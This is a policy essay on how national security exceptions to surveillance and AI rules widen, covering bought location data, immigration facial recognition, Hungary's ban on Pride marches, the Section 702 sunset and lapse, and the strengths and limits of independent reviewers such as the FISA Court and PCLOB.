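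In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Intelligence agencies have maintained that the ruling does not apply to data they buy on the open market, because they are not forcing anyone to hand it over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data on these grounds, and the NSA has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. The federal law that limits what phone companies may hand over does not cover most data brokers.

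Supporters of letting agencies buy commercial data point out that foreign governments and private firms can buy the same data, so a ban would restrict only American agencies. But unlike advertisers, agencies can arrest people or put them on watchlists. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence concluded in 2022 that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person.

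No law contains an exception for buying this data. Agencies rely on a gap in the rules, so their activity can grow without anyone rewriting or reinterpreting an exception.

### Profiling a whole city

An invented example shows what AI adds. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to find possible extremists in an American city of one million people.

The agency buys a month of location records for 200,000 phones. Each phone's location is recorded every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, which gives 200,000 × 96 × 30 = 576 million records. An AI system works out where each phone's owner probably lives and works, and matches the addresses to names in public records. It then searches for each person's public posts and notes their politics, religion and friends. Finally, it checks the agency's stored Section 702 messages and finds that 500 of these residents have written to foreign targets.

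If an analyst needed three hours to build each profile, 200,000 profiles would take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for about 300 people. At ten cents a profile, the AI system would do it for $20,000. For most of history, the cost of labour protected ordinary people from this kind of attention, so no law had to forbid it.

Even if the system matched 99% of the phones to the right person, 2,000 residents would have a profile containing someone else's movements.

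Each dataset could be lawful by itself, according to the agencies' interpretation of the law. The agency bought the location data, the residents published their posts, and the FISA Court approved the programme that gathered the messages. It is less clear whether the agency may combine them. Intelligence agencies need an authorised purpose to keep information about Americans, and a foreign intelligence reason to search Section 702 data for a named American. Restore the Fourth worries that an analyst could avoid those rules by asking an AI system to list every message that might concern terrorism, because the request would name nobody. The FISA Court reportedly considers some filters to be searches, so judges might not accept this, but they could rule on it only if they learned of it.

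A court might also extend the *Carpenter* ruling, since the justices were troubled by how much a complete record of someone's movements reveals. But people would not know they were in the database, so they would have little chance to sue. There is no public evidence that an agency has built such a system, but the words "any lawful use" might not prevent it.

### Facial recognition on American streets

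US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The technology news site 404 Media reported its existence in June 2025, based on leaked emails. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers entering and leaving the country. According to a government document that 404 Media later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government can keep the new photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago claimed in a lawsuit in January 2026 that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

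A quick scan may help an officer release someone who is in the country legally, or identify someone who gives a false name or carries false papers. But officers may trust a wrong match. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said immigration officials had told his committee that a match could outweigh a birth certificate.

This looks like ordinary immigration enforcement, not a national security exception. The Department of Homeland Security included the app in its public list of AI uses, which the White House budget office requires for ordinary systems but not for national security systems. The budget office's safeguards for high-impact AI should therefore apply. When the department published the list in January 2026, the immigration agency had not finished assessing the app's effects, but agencies had until April to put the safeguards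 in place.

The reuse of border photographs is a fairly clear case of function creep. Travellers were photographed so that an officer could check their passports, and other officers now use the same pictures to identify people in the street. Congress did not vote on this change, and the public learned of it from a leak.

### Hungary's banned gatherings

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law banning gatherings that break its rules on showing homosexuality to children. The law was obviously aimed at Budapest Pride, the city's annual march for gay and transgender people. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people who commit any petty offence. Attending a banned gathering is one such offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

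The government justified the ban as child protection and did not rely on national security. The change extended police power, and parliament made it openly in a fast vote.

The EU's AI Act should restrict Hungary's use of facial recognition on people at banned marches, because police use falls within the Act. Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes for which police may use live facial recognition. But Hungarian police send still images to a state forensic institute for matching, so the government could argue that the system is not live. In that case only the rules for high-risk systems would apply, and those do not start until December 2027. Civil rights groups argued that if the institute matched images during or soon after a march, the effect on the marchers would be the same as live identification.

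More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite the ban, and police said in July that they would not fine participants. The law might still have discouraged others who feared being recognised, though there is no way to count them.

### Scoring the cases

| Measure | "Any lawful use" term | Supply-chain law | Bought data | Immigration app | Hungarian law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
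| Purposes | Yes: anything lawful | Yes: from sabotage to openly stated limits | Unknown | Yes: from border checks to street stops | Yes: all petty offences |
| People covered | Unknown | Yes: a US company with no hostile motive | Yes: people under no suspicion | Yes: anyone officers stop | Yes: peaceful marchers |
| Data | Unknown: may include bought data | Not applicable | Yes: locations and browsing | Yes: new photographs of people stopped | Little change |
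| Tools | Yes: general-purpose AI | Yes: covers an AI model's built-in limits | Unknown: the Pentagon wanted AI analysis | Yes: face matching by phone | Little change |
| Agencies with access | Little change so far | No change | Yes: several intelligence agencies | Yes: immigration officers away from the border | No change |
| Duration | Unknown | No change to the law | No end date | No end date | No end date |

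Only the supply-chain law is clearly a national security exception that has widened. Unlike the phone records programme, it widened in open court, with a published dissent and a possible rehearing. The "any lawful use" term removes a private limit in an area that AI laws had already left to the security agencies. It could greatly expand the use of AI on Americans or barely change it, depending on what the agencies do with it.

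The missing evidence matters most for that term. The public does not know how many companies have accepted it, what their contracts say about surveillance, or how government lawyers interpret the laws it relies on. In the American surveillance cases, such details came out only after leaks and lawsuits, which took four to twelve years. The absence of any known abuse by late 2026, less than a year after Hegseth's instruction, is therefore weak evidence that the agencies have used their new freedom sparingly.

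## Do sunset clauses keep exceptions narrow?

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, have helped to narrow surveillance powers in the United States, but mostly when the public already knew how agencies were using them. Congress has faced eight expiry dates for the main surveillance powers it created after September 11. It renewed the powers with few changes or made them permanent at the three dates before the Snowden leaks of June 2013. At the five dates since, it has changed the powers or let them lapse, though in 2024 it both widened and restricted Section 702. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but agencies can keep collecting under it until about March 2027.

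### Why an end date might help

Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses correct an imbalance between Congress and the president. Members of Congress avoid votes on security because they fear the political consequences, and courts usually defer to the president. Presidents read their powers broadly and keep the details secret. Unlike a permanent power, one with a sunset clause lapses if Congress does nothing, so the president has to persuade Congress that it is still worth having.

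An end date also weakens the president's veto. If Congress votes to repeal a permanent power, the president can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Stopping a renewal takes only 218 representatives, or 41 senators, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Congress can also attach a restriction to the renewal, and the president must then accept it or lose the power.

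Having to persuade Congress to renew a power should push agencies to disclose more. Before the 2024 renewal of Section 702, the government declassified what Lauenroth calls an unprecedented number of court opinions, internal rules and government assessments of FBI searches.

For contrast, he looks at Congress's authorisation of military force after September 11, which had no end date. Congress rejected broader wording that President Bush had proposed and limited the authorisation to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Members also assumed they could revise it later. Presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times, including for operations in Niger, Somalia and Yemen, and have applied it to the Islamic State, which emerged years after the attacks.

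To estimate what a sunset would have changed, Lauenroth treats past votes as if they had been votes on renewal. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq, but the Senate never voted on the bill, so the authorisation stayed in force. If it had been about to expire, the same House vote would have ended it. This assumes members would vote the same way when their votes took immediate effect, which is doubtful. Lauenroth himself argues that an approaching expiry would have put Congress under overwhelming pressure to renew the 2001 authorisation.

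### Eight expiry dates

Congress put end dates on only part of the Patriot Act. *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a guide by the digital rights group CDT, reported that 16 of more than 150 provisions were due to expire and that some of the most controversial had no end date.

After 2006, three powers still had a sunset clause: the business records power in Section 215; roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones; and the "lone wolf" power, which Congress added in 2004 to cover foreigners suspected of terrorism but not linked to any group.

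| Power | Expiry date | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Patriot Act provisions | 31 December 2005 | After short extensions, made 14 permanent in March 2006 and renewed two until the end of 2009 | Mostly made permanent |
| Business records, roving wiretaps, lone wolf | 31 December 2009 | Extended them four times, finally to June 2015 | Renewed unchanged |
| The same three | 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act | Narrowed: no bulk collection |
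| The same three | 15 December 2019, moved to 15 March 2020 | Failed to agree on a renewal | Lapsed |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Renewed unchanged |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2017, moved to January 2018 | Renewed it until the end of 2023 | Slightly narrowed: rules on searches, and conditions on restarting "about" collection |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2023, moved to April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Both: more companies and subjects covered, tighter rules on FBI searches |
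| Section 702 | 20 April 2026, moved to 12 June | Failed to agree on a renewal | Lapsed, but collection continues |

When the PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses first came up for renewal, Congress removed most of the end dates. In July 2005 the House passed a bill that lifted them from almost all the controversial provisions and made only small changes to a few, according to JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006). The final law added the "relevant" requirement, which the FISA Court secretly interpreted broadly two months later.

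The renewals of 2009 to 2011 were closer to routine. Congress passed four extensions in about 17 months, including one of 90 days that was meant to allow more debate. During those 90 days, Matthew Waxman, a law professor, expected Congress to extend all three powers again (Waxman and Masters, in *Extending Patriot Act Powers*), and it did so for four years. The bulk collection under Section 215 was still secret during these renewals. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, the rule change that let NSA analysts search its data for Americans was also still secret.

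In 2015 Congress knew what it was renewing. The Lawfare article *The Virtue of Sunsets?* points out that the USA FREEDOM Act came two years after the leaks, and that without a deadline the debate might have dragged on and the programme might have survived intact. The Second Circuit's ruling against the programme a few weeks before the deadline also pushed Congress to act.

In 2020 the House and Senate passed different renewal bills and never agreed on one. The NSA had stopped using the call records programme a year earlier, which made that part of the law easier to give up.

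The 2024 renewal of Section 702 shows that an end date can also help widen a power. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the statute. In 2024, the government's supporters used the renewal to reverse a court defeat over which companies had to help, and to add drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, called the companies now covered "a dizzying range".

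### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years. As the deadline approached, Congress had one bill that would have renewed the power without changes and another that would have required a warrant to search for Americans and narrowed the definition of a company that must assist. Congress passed neither. In April 2026 it instead passed extensions of 10 and 45 days, which moved the deadline to 12 June.

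On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call reported that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. Some of the Republicans, such as Thomas Massie, objected that the FBI could search Americans' messages without a warrant. Most Democrats were refusing to negotiate until President Trump reversed the choice of Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called it a "show vote" that Republican leaders knew they would lose.

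The extension would have passed if eleven members had changed sides, so either group could have saved it. But many of the members who let the power lapse objected to the person who would oversee it rather than its terms. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a longtime supporter of Section 702, said that giving Pulte access to searches about Americans would be like giving a machine gun to a five-year-old. A few hours after the vote, Trump announced a different nominee for the permanent post, Jay Clayton, but the House had already left for recess. The repeal took effect automatically the next day.

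### What the lapse stopped

Nearly all Section 702 surveillance continued after 12 June because the 2008 law contains a transition clause. The clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued under Section 702 in force until it expires. The FISA Court reportedly approved a year of surveillance on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027.

That gives the agencies 278 days after the statute ended, largely because of when the court happened to give its yearly approval. If the approval had come on 11 June, they would have had almost a full year, and if it had been due to expire on 20 June, they would have had eight days.

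Lawmakers disagreed about whether companies would cooperate. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that phone and internet companies would lose their protection against lawsuits. Himes said that no court had tested the theory that collection could continue.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the transition rules keep the protection against lawsuits for existing directives, and that the FISA Court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law that expired in February 2008 with a similar clause, is a close precedent. The government asked the FISA Court to force a company to obey a directive issued before that law expired, and the court held that the directive was still valid and that it could enforce it.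 An appeals court upheld the result without discussing jurisdiction.

Himes was therefore right that nobody had tested this clause, but the government had good reason to expect to win. It is less clear whether an agency can serve a directive on a company that had not received one before the lapse, since the clause mentions only directives already issued.

Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a court order under FISA's original test for each target whose messages it collects from American companies. Agencies could not prepare applications for all of Section 702's roughly 350,000 targets, and many targets would not meet the test.

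Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking that the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and find other ways to collect on them. They also asked the agencies to draft, if necessary, an executive order "to remedy the gap left by the lapse". Such an order might put surveillance under the president's own rules, without the FISA Court's yearly review. After 2001, the president claimed the power to act outside the statute. If a lapse led to surveillance outside the statute again, Americans could have fewer protections than under a flawed renewal.

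When Section 215 of the Patriot Act expires, by contrast, the much narrower business records law from before 2001 comes back into force, PCLOB explains. But the sunset did not apply to investigations already under way. An investigation of a whole terrorist group can stay open for decades, so the FBI could keep using the power against that group long after it expired.

### The race to renew before January

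In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, starting in January. Supporters of Section 702 now wanted to renew it before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico that the plan was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, explaining that if renewal waited until the new year, "it's going to be a very different 702".

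The Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA also wrote to Congress that month, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. On 12 November, 27 groups, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. They argued that Democrats and privacy-minded Republicans will have more leverage in the next Congress to add protections such as a warrant requirement (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

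Both sides therefore expected an open renewal in 2027 to produce a narrower power, but they disagreed about whether to allow one.

In the first week of December 2026, Section 702 had expired and not been renewed, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported on 4 December that it was unclear whether the final defence bill would renew Section 702, and whether any renewal would require a warrant.

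### Does Congress really reconsider?

The law professor Emily Berman thinks sunset clauses do not keep exceptions narrow. Her paper *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) compares what Congress expected of sunsets in counterterrorism laws with what they achieved, and finds that they failed to make Congress seriously reconsider the laws. Berman argues that supporters of sunsets make mistaken assumptions about how the world will change before a law expires, and overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

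Berman also argues that sunsets do harm. Legislators who worry that a law is excessive insist on an end date, which makes the law easier to pass. If Congress then renews it without much thought, the excess becomes permanent.

Her article fits the record up to 2013 well. The changes of 2015, 2018 and 2024 and the two lapses fit it badly, but they came after she wrote it. Lauenroth relies on this later record, and three pieces of his evidence need weighing.

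He notes that the 2018 and 2024 renewals passed with 61% to 66% of the votes in each house, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He infers that the new privacy protections might not have become law without the sunset. But the votes were on whole packages, and members who wanted stronger protections often voted no, so the totals are weak evidence of how many would have supported the protections alone.

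Lauenroth also counts five Lawfare articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018 and 27 in 2023, the year before the renewal. This is a rough measure from one specialist website, and disclosures of improper FBI searches were also driving the debate in 2023. He accepts that leaks and investigations usually start such debates, and that an approaching expiry makes them more serious.

His third argument answers Berman's charge that sunsets encourage overreach. He writes that Congress also overreacts in permanent laws, such as the 2001 and 2002 authorisations of force. Lawmakers may add a sunset because they suspect that they are overreacting, in which case the sunset would not cause the overreaction. That is plausible, but the two laws show only that Congress can overreach without a sunset, and a sunset could still win the last few votes for a bill that overreaches. In April 2024 House leaders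 shortened the proposed renewal of Section 702 from five years to two to win over reluctant Republicans, and the bill that then passed widened the range of companies covered. That is close to what Berman describes, although the shorter term also brought the question back within two years.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues more generally that temporary laws lack their claimed benefits and harm the political process. Much of that debate concerns budgets, where a temporary law can make a policy look cheaper than it is, so the debate applies only loosely to surveillance.

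The objection about gridlock looks stronger after 2026. Lauenroth compares the risk to a government shutdown and argues that a power should have majority support. But he admits in a footnote that 41 senators can block a renewal that most of Congress wants. And the House majority that refused the extension in June did not agree about the power itself.

### What made the difference

Prior disclosure best distinguishes the renewals that changed a power from those that did not. All three expiries before the Snowden leaks left the powers roughly as they were, and all five afterwards changed them. But eight cases are few, and other things changed after 2013. For example, a 2019 inspector general's report found serious errors in the FBI's applications to the FISA Court during its investigation of Russia and the Trump campaign, which made some Republicans more suspicious of the law. To affect a vote,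 disclosure also has to come before it. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the court's March ruling within 15 days, but it was still secret when the House voted in June.

Opponents also need a chance to propose changes. Congress used dedicated bills to narrow Section 215 in 2015 and to tighten the rules on FBI searches in 2018 and 2024. When it put extensions into defence or spending bills, as in 2009, 2019 and 2023, the powers continued unchanged. A member who dislikes one clause of a defence bill has to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Attaching an extension to another bill can be a reasonable way to gain a few weeks, but the one proposed for Section 702 could extend it for years.

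Each side's bargaining power depends partly on what happens if nobody agrees. An abrupt end to Section 702 would have pushed Congress hard to accept whatever text was available. The transition clause removed most of that pressure in June, so members could refuse an extension without ending the surveillance. The clause also meant the agencies lost little from the lapse, so Congress's willingness to let the power end won't really be tested until March 2027.

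The length of a renewal seems to matter less. Frequent renewals did not restrain the wiretapping or phone records programmes, because the people renewing them heard only from the government. The very short extensions of 2011 and 2026 mainly postponed decisions. France has also repeatedly extended its surveillance experiments, despite weak evidence that they worked. A two-year renewal did, however, bring the dispute over which companies must assist back to Congress in 2026, whereas a five-year renewal would have left the wider definition in place until 2029.

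## Does independent review hold exceptions to their terms?

Independent reviewers have often made security agencies follow the wording of an exception, but they have seldom stopped the exception from growing. In February 2025, for example, the FISA Court rejected rules for using Section 702 surveillance against drug trafficking, and approved stricter ones in April. Most other American reviewers cannot block anything, and President Trump dismissed many of them in early 2025. AI makes their job harder, because a reviewer has to understand the software as well as the law.

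### Six reviewers compared

What a reviewer can achieve depends largely on when it acts, what it can see, whether it can stop a use, and who can remove it. The table uses these four criteria to compare the main American reviewers, two European reviewers that can block surveillance, and the officials who oversee AI inside US agencies.

| Reviewer | When it acts | What it sees | Can it stop a use? | Who can remove its members |
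|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Beforehand, and yearly for Section 702 | What the government files, including reports of violations | Yes | Not the president: its members are federal judges with life tenure |
| Inspectors general | Usually afterwards | Agency files and staff | No | The president, after telling Congress why |
| PCLOB | Mostly afterwards | Classified counterterrorism records | No | Disputed in court |
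| British Judicial Commissioners | Beforehand, after a minister | The warrant application; inspectors check records later | Yes | Both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions |
| Dutch review board (TIB) | Beforehand, after a minister | The agency's request and the minister's approval | Yes | The government, on grounds listed in law |
| AI officers and boards in US agencies | Before and during use | Potentially everything the agency holds | Yes, but officers can also waive safeguards | The agency's head |

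In the United States, the FISA Court can refuse a request, but it depends on the government for its facts. Inspectors general, by contrast, can read the files and question the staff, but they can only recommend changes.

### A court that hears one side

The FISA Court normally hears only from the government. Judges also approve ordinary search warrants without hearing from the suspect, but a suspect who goes to trial can challenge the warrant there. Most people under FISA surveillance never learn of it, so the judge's questions may be the only challenge an application faces.

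From 1979 to 2012, the government submitted about 34,000 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused 11. These figures, which critics cite as proof that the court approves anything, count only final decisions. The court's lawyers read drafts first, and the government can amend or withdraw an application before the judge rules. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of applications over three months in 2013. Fuller figures, which courts began publishing after 2015, show that judges changed or refused about 21% of the 1,752 applications in 2016. They changed 339, refused 26 in part and refused 9 completely.

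Neither set of figures shows whether the approvals were correct. A high approval rate could mean that government lawyers bring only sound cases or that judges are lenient. The Justice Department's inspector general produced better evidence in March 2020 by comparing 29 FBI applications with the files meant to support them. The FBI could not find four of the files. The inspector general found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25 applications, about 20 per application on average. The department later judged only a few of the errors important. Judges had approved all 29 applications, but they had no practical way to check them against the FBI's files.

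Congress tried to make the court's hearings less one-sided with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The court must keep a panel of outside advisers with security clearances, and it must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) notes that the court must now appoint advisers in every yearly review of Section 702. The advisers can argue against the government, but they don't represent the targets and cannot appeal.

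The advisers' most visible success concerned FBI searches. The FBI's rules did not require agents to record which searches were for Americans or why they ran those searches. After hearing from advisers, a judge refused to approve the rules in October 2018, and an appeals court agreed in July 2019. The FBI then had to start keeping those records, but it still ran improper searches in 2020 and early 2021.

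The court has nearly always let Section 702 surveillance continue while demanding fixes. When it renewed the programme in 2024, it found that some FBI staff were still misapplying the search rules, but it approved the certification with reporting requirements, according to a case summary by Blakeway-Phillips (2025). In 2026 it renewed the programme again while objecting to the agencies' filter tools. Refusing outright would cut off surveillance that officials call vital, so a threat to refuse renewal is hard to carry out.

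### The drug trafficking certification

In April 2024 Congress added drugs to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. The definition now includes information about the international production, distribution or financing of opioids, cocaine and other drugs that cause overdose deaths, and about their ingredients. The government then asked the court to approve drug trafficking as a new subject for Section 702, and submitted rules for choosing targets and for keeping and searching their messages.

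FISA sets a higher standard for information about Americans. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about an American must be necessary to that ability. In February 2025 the court found the government's request generally lawful. However, it held that the NSA's and CIA's rules for keeping and searching messages violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, on the narrow ground that they did not include the necessity standard (ODNI, 2025).

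Suppose the NSA targets a chemical broker abroad who emails a pharmacist in Ohio about a late delivery of a legal solvent. The email mentions a supplier that also sells ingredients for fentanyl, so it relates to drug trafficking. The pharmacist's name is necessary only if the government needs it for something like working out how the supplier ships its goods. Under the rejected rules, an analyst might have kept the name whether or not it was necessary.

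The government added the standard, and the court approved the new version on 9 April 2025, according to ODNI's yearly statistics release. Only the NSA and CIA may use the messages. The FBI can give technical help but does not receive the messages for its own work. This limit matters because drug trafficking inside the United States is mostly a police matter, and FBI searches had caused most of the programme's earlier trouble.

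In 2006, a judge on the court approved the phone records programme within days and wrote no opinion. This time the court gave written reasons, which the government published in August 2025. According to ODNI, in a parallel review of the programme's other subjects, the court appointed outside advisers to assess whether the government's arguments about drugs would affect those subjects too.

But the correction only restored a standard already in FISA. The court had no power to decide whether drug trafficking belonged in a foreign intelligence law, because Congress had already put it there. The court held the agencies to the terms of the exception, but only after Congress had widened those terms by adding a new subject to Section 702.

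### What an inspector general found in the FBI's files

Inspectors general can find problems that an application would never mention. A national security letter is an FBI demand for phone, internet, bank or credit records, which an FBI official can sign without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act let field office heads sign these letters and dropped the requirement that the records concern a suspected foreign agent. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 47,000 in 2005.

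Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to examine these letters, and the review was published in March 2007. The inspector general's staff read 77 investigation files, containing 293 letters, in four field offices. In 17 of the files, they found a total of 22 possible violations of law or policy that the FBI had not reported. In some cases a company had sent more than the FBI had asked for. The whole FBI had reported only 26 possible violations between 2003 and 2005, so this small sample nearly doubled the known total. The inspector general saw no reason to think these files were unusual.

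The review also uncovered 739 "exigent letters" that a headquarters unit had sent to three phone companies. In the letters, the unit claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow, but often there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. The inspector general found no deliberate abuse, and thought agents could have obtained most of the records lawfully. The FBI banned the letters and built a computer system to catch incomplete requests. A follow-up review in 2014 found that compliance had improved.

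However, the inspector general could not settle what the law meant. In response to a later review of the exigent letters, the FBI argued that a statute already let it obtain some phone records without any legal process. In January 2010 the OLC agreed in an opinion that remains secret. The FBI said it did not plan to rely on this reading, but a review that had ended the use of exigent letters also prompted an opinion that could justify a similar practice.

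### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense and State departments but not the one at the Justice Department. The law lets a president remove inspectors general, but Trump did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each case that have been required since 2022.

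Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule can make a dismissal more embarrassing, but it does not make an inspector general's job secure. The offices continued under acting heads, who may be as diligent as the people they replaced. But the president can dismiss them too, and they know their predecessors were dismissed.

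### A board with one member

PCLOB, which produced the 2014 report on phone records, lost its quorum in the same week. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the board's Democratic members to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

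LeBlanc and Felten sued, and the case came before Walton, who had disciplined the NSA over its phone records searches in 2009. PCLOB's statute has no provision on whether the president can remove members at will. In May 2025 Walton inferred from the board's purpose that the president could not, because members would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered LeBlanc and Felten reinstated. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the appeal.

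The appeal then waited for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect the commissioners from dismissal at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rested on the commission's power to write binding rules, decide cases and sue. PCLOB only investigates the government and publishes advice, so its former members can argue that the reasoning does not apply to them. They would still have to persuade the judges that Congress meant to protect them from removal, even though the law does not mention it. In mid-November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the appeals court to rule for them.

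Meanwhile the board continued to publish through its staff. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press that a single member can issue a statement in her own name but not a board report. Under rules the full board had adopted in October 2024, its staff published the study of Section 702 in April 2026, eighteen days before the power was due to expire. The staff found the programme valuable and thought recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the fall in FBI searches might reflect hesitation that could cause agents to miss threats.

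That warning matters because a reviewer that counted only abuses would miss cases of too much caution. But Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics at the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology who refused to treat the study as the board's work. When the board reported on phone records in 2014, two members published their disagreement, so readers could compare the arguments. In 2026 the board had only one member, so no other member could disagree with the study.

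### Reviewers who can refuse

Britain's Judicial Commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister signs them. They judge whether the minister's decision was lawful, necessary and proportionate. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads them, to reconsider, but cannot go ahead without approval. An urgent warrant can take effect at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. The prime minister appoints commissioners for renewable three-year terms, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister. A government can generally remove one early only if both houses of Parliament agree.

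Independent review failed at MI5 for several years. Staff knew from late 2014 of serious problems with how the agency stored and deleted data from warrants, but MI5 did not tell the commissioners until 2019. Ministers and, later, judges approved warrants on the assumption that the safeguards were working. The commissioners had the power to refuse, but they did not know about the problem. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully.

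The Netherlands went further on expertise. Since 2018 a three-member board, the TIB, has checked ministers' approvals for hacking, cable interception and other intrusive methods before agencies use them. If it finds an approval unlawful, the agency cannot proceed. At least two members must have been judges, so the third seat can go to a technical specialist. Bert Hubert, a software developer, held that seat until he resigned in 2022 over a plan to reduce the board's role.

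Dutch intelligence agencies complained that prior approval was too slow and rigid for work against state hackers, who constantly change servers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks from the TIB, which reviews operations in advance, to a second watchdog that supervises them as they run and can order the agencies to stop. The law also let the agencies appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Review remained binding, but the TIB could refuse less in advance.

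### Deeks and the double black box

All of these reviewers developed to review human decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI will make secret agencies much harder to oversee. In a podcast about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe the outer box as the secrecy around national security work and the inner box as the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow.

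Overseers of secret work try to check that officials act lawfully and effectively and can justify what they did. AI makes each of these checks harder, according to a Just Security essay on Deeks's argument. A reviewer who already has trouble learning what an agency did must also work out whether a particular AI tool complies with the law. Government lawyers may struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a contractor trained it. A Lawfare review of Deeks's book adds that legislators may not know whether AI helped write a key intelligence report, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it hit the wrong target. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that Congress will try very hard to oversee these uses of AI, because both parties see the technology as essential to competing with other countries. She does not believe any single reform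 would solve the problem.

The surveillance record supports her argument about the outer box, government secrecy. The NSA's use of an alert list violated the FISA Court's rules for years before the judges learned of it, and the list used no modern AI.

Her argument about the inner box is more open to dispute. A reviewer cannot rerun an analyst's judgment, but can give an AI system the same request a thousand times, changing only a name or nationality, and see whether the answer changes. This does not explain the system's reasoning, but it can show whether the system treats similar people differently. The test requires access to the actual system, so the outer box may matter more than the inner one.

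### What a reviewer of AI needs

Suppose an intelligence agency gives analysts an AI assistant that searches stored messages, and an analyst asks it to list people in Ohio who might be helping a foreign government. The request contains no names, so a reviewer who saw only the request would learn little about the search. The assistant may have read 4,000 messages and returned 12 names, and the reviewer would see none of them.

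Reviewers need access to the system itself, its standing instructions, the databases it can reach and the supplier's contract. A reviewer who sees only the agency's written policy cannot tell whether the software follows it. Justice Department lawyers, for example, had to examine the software to judge the FBI's filter tool.

Logs have to record who asked, what the assistant opened, which version of the model answered, and what the analyst did next. In the Ohio case, they would have to list all 4,000 messages. An agency that keeps such detailed logs also creates a new store of private information, so it must limit who can read them.

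The reviewer also needs technical staff who can interpret all this. Britain's commissioners can consult a panel of technology experts. PCLOB had a computer scientist, Felten, as a member, but he was one of the two members who sued over their dismissals.

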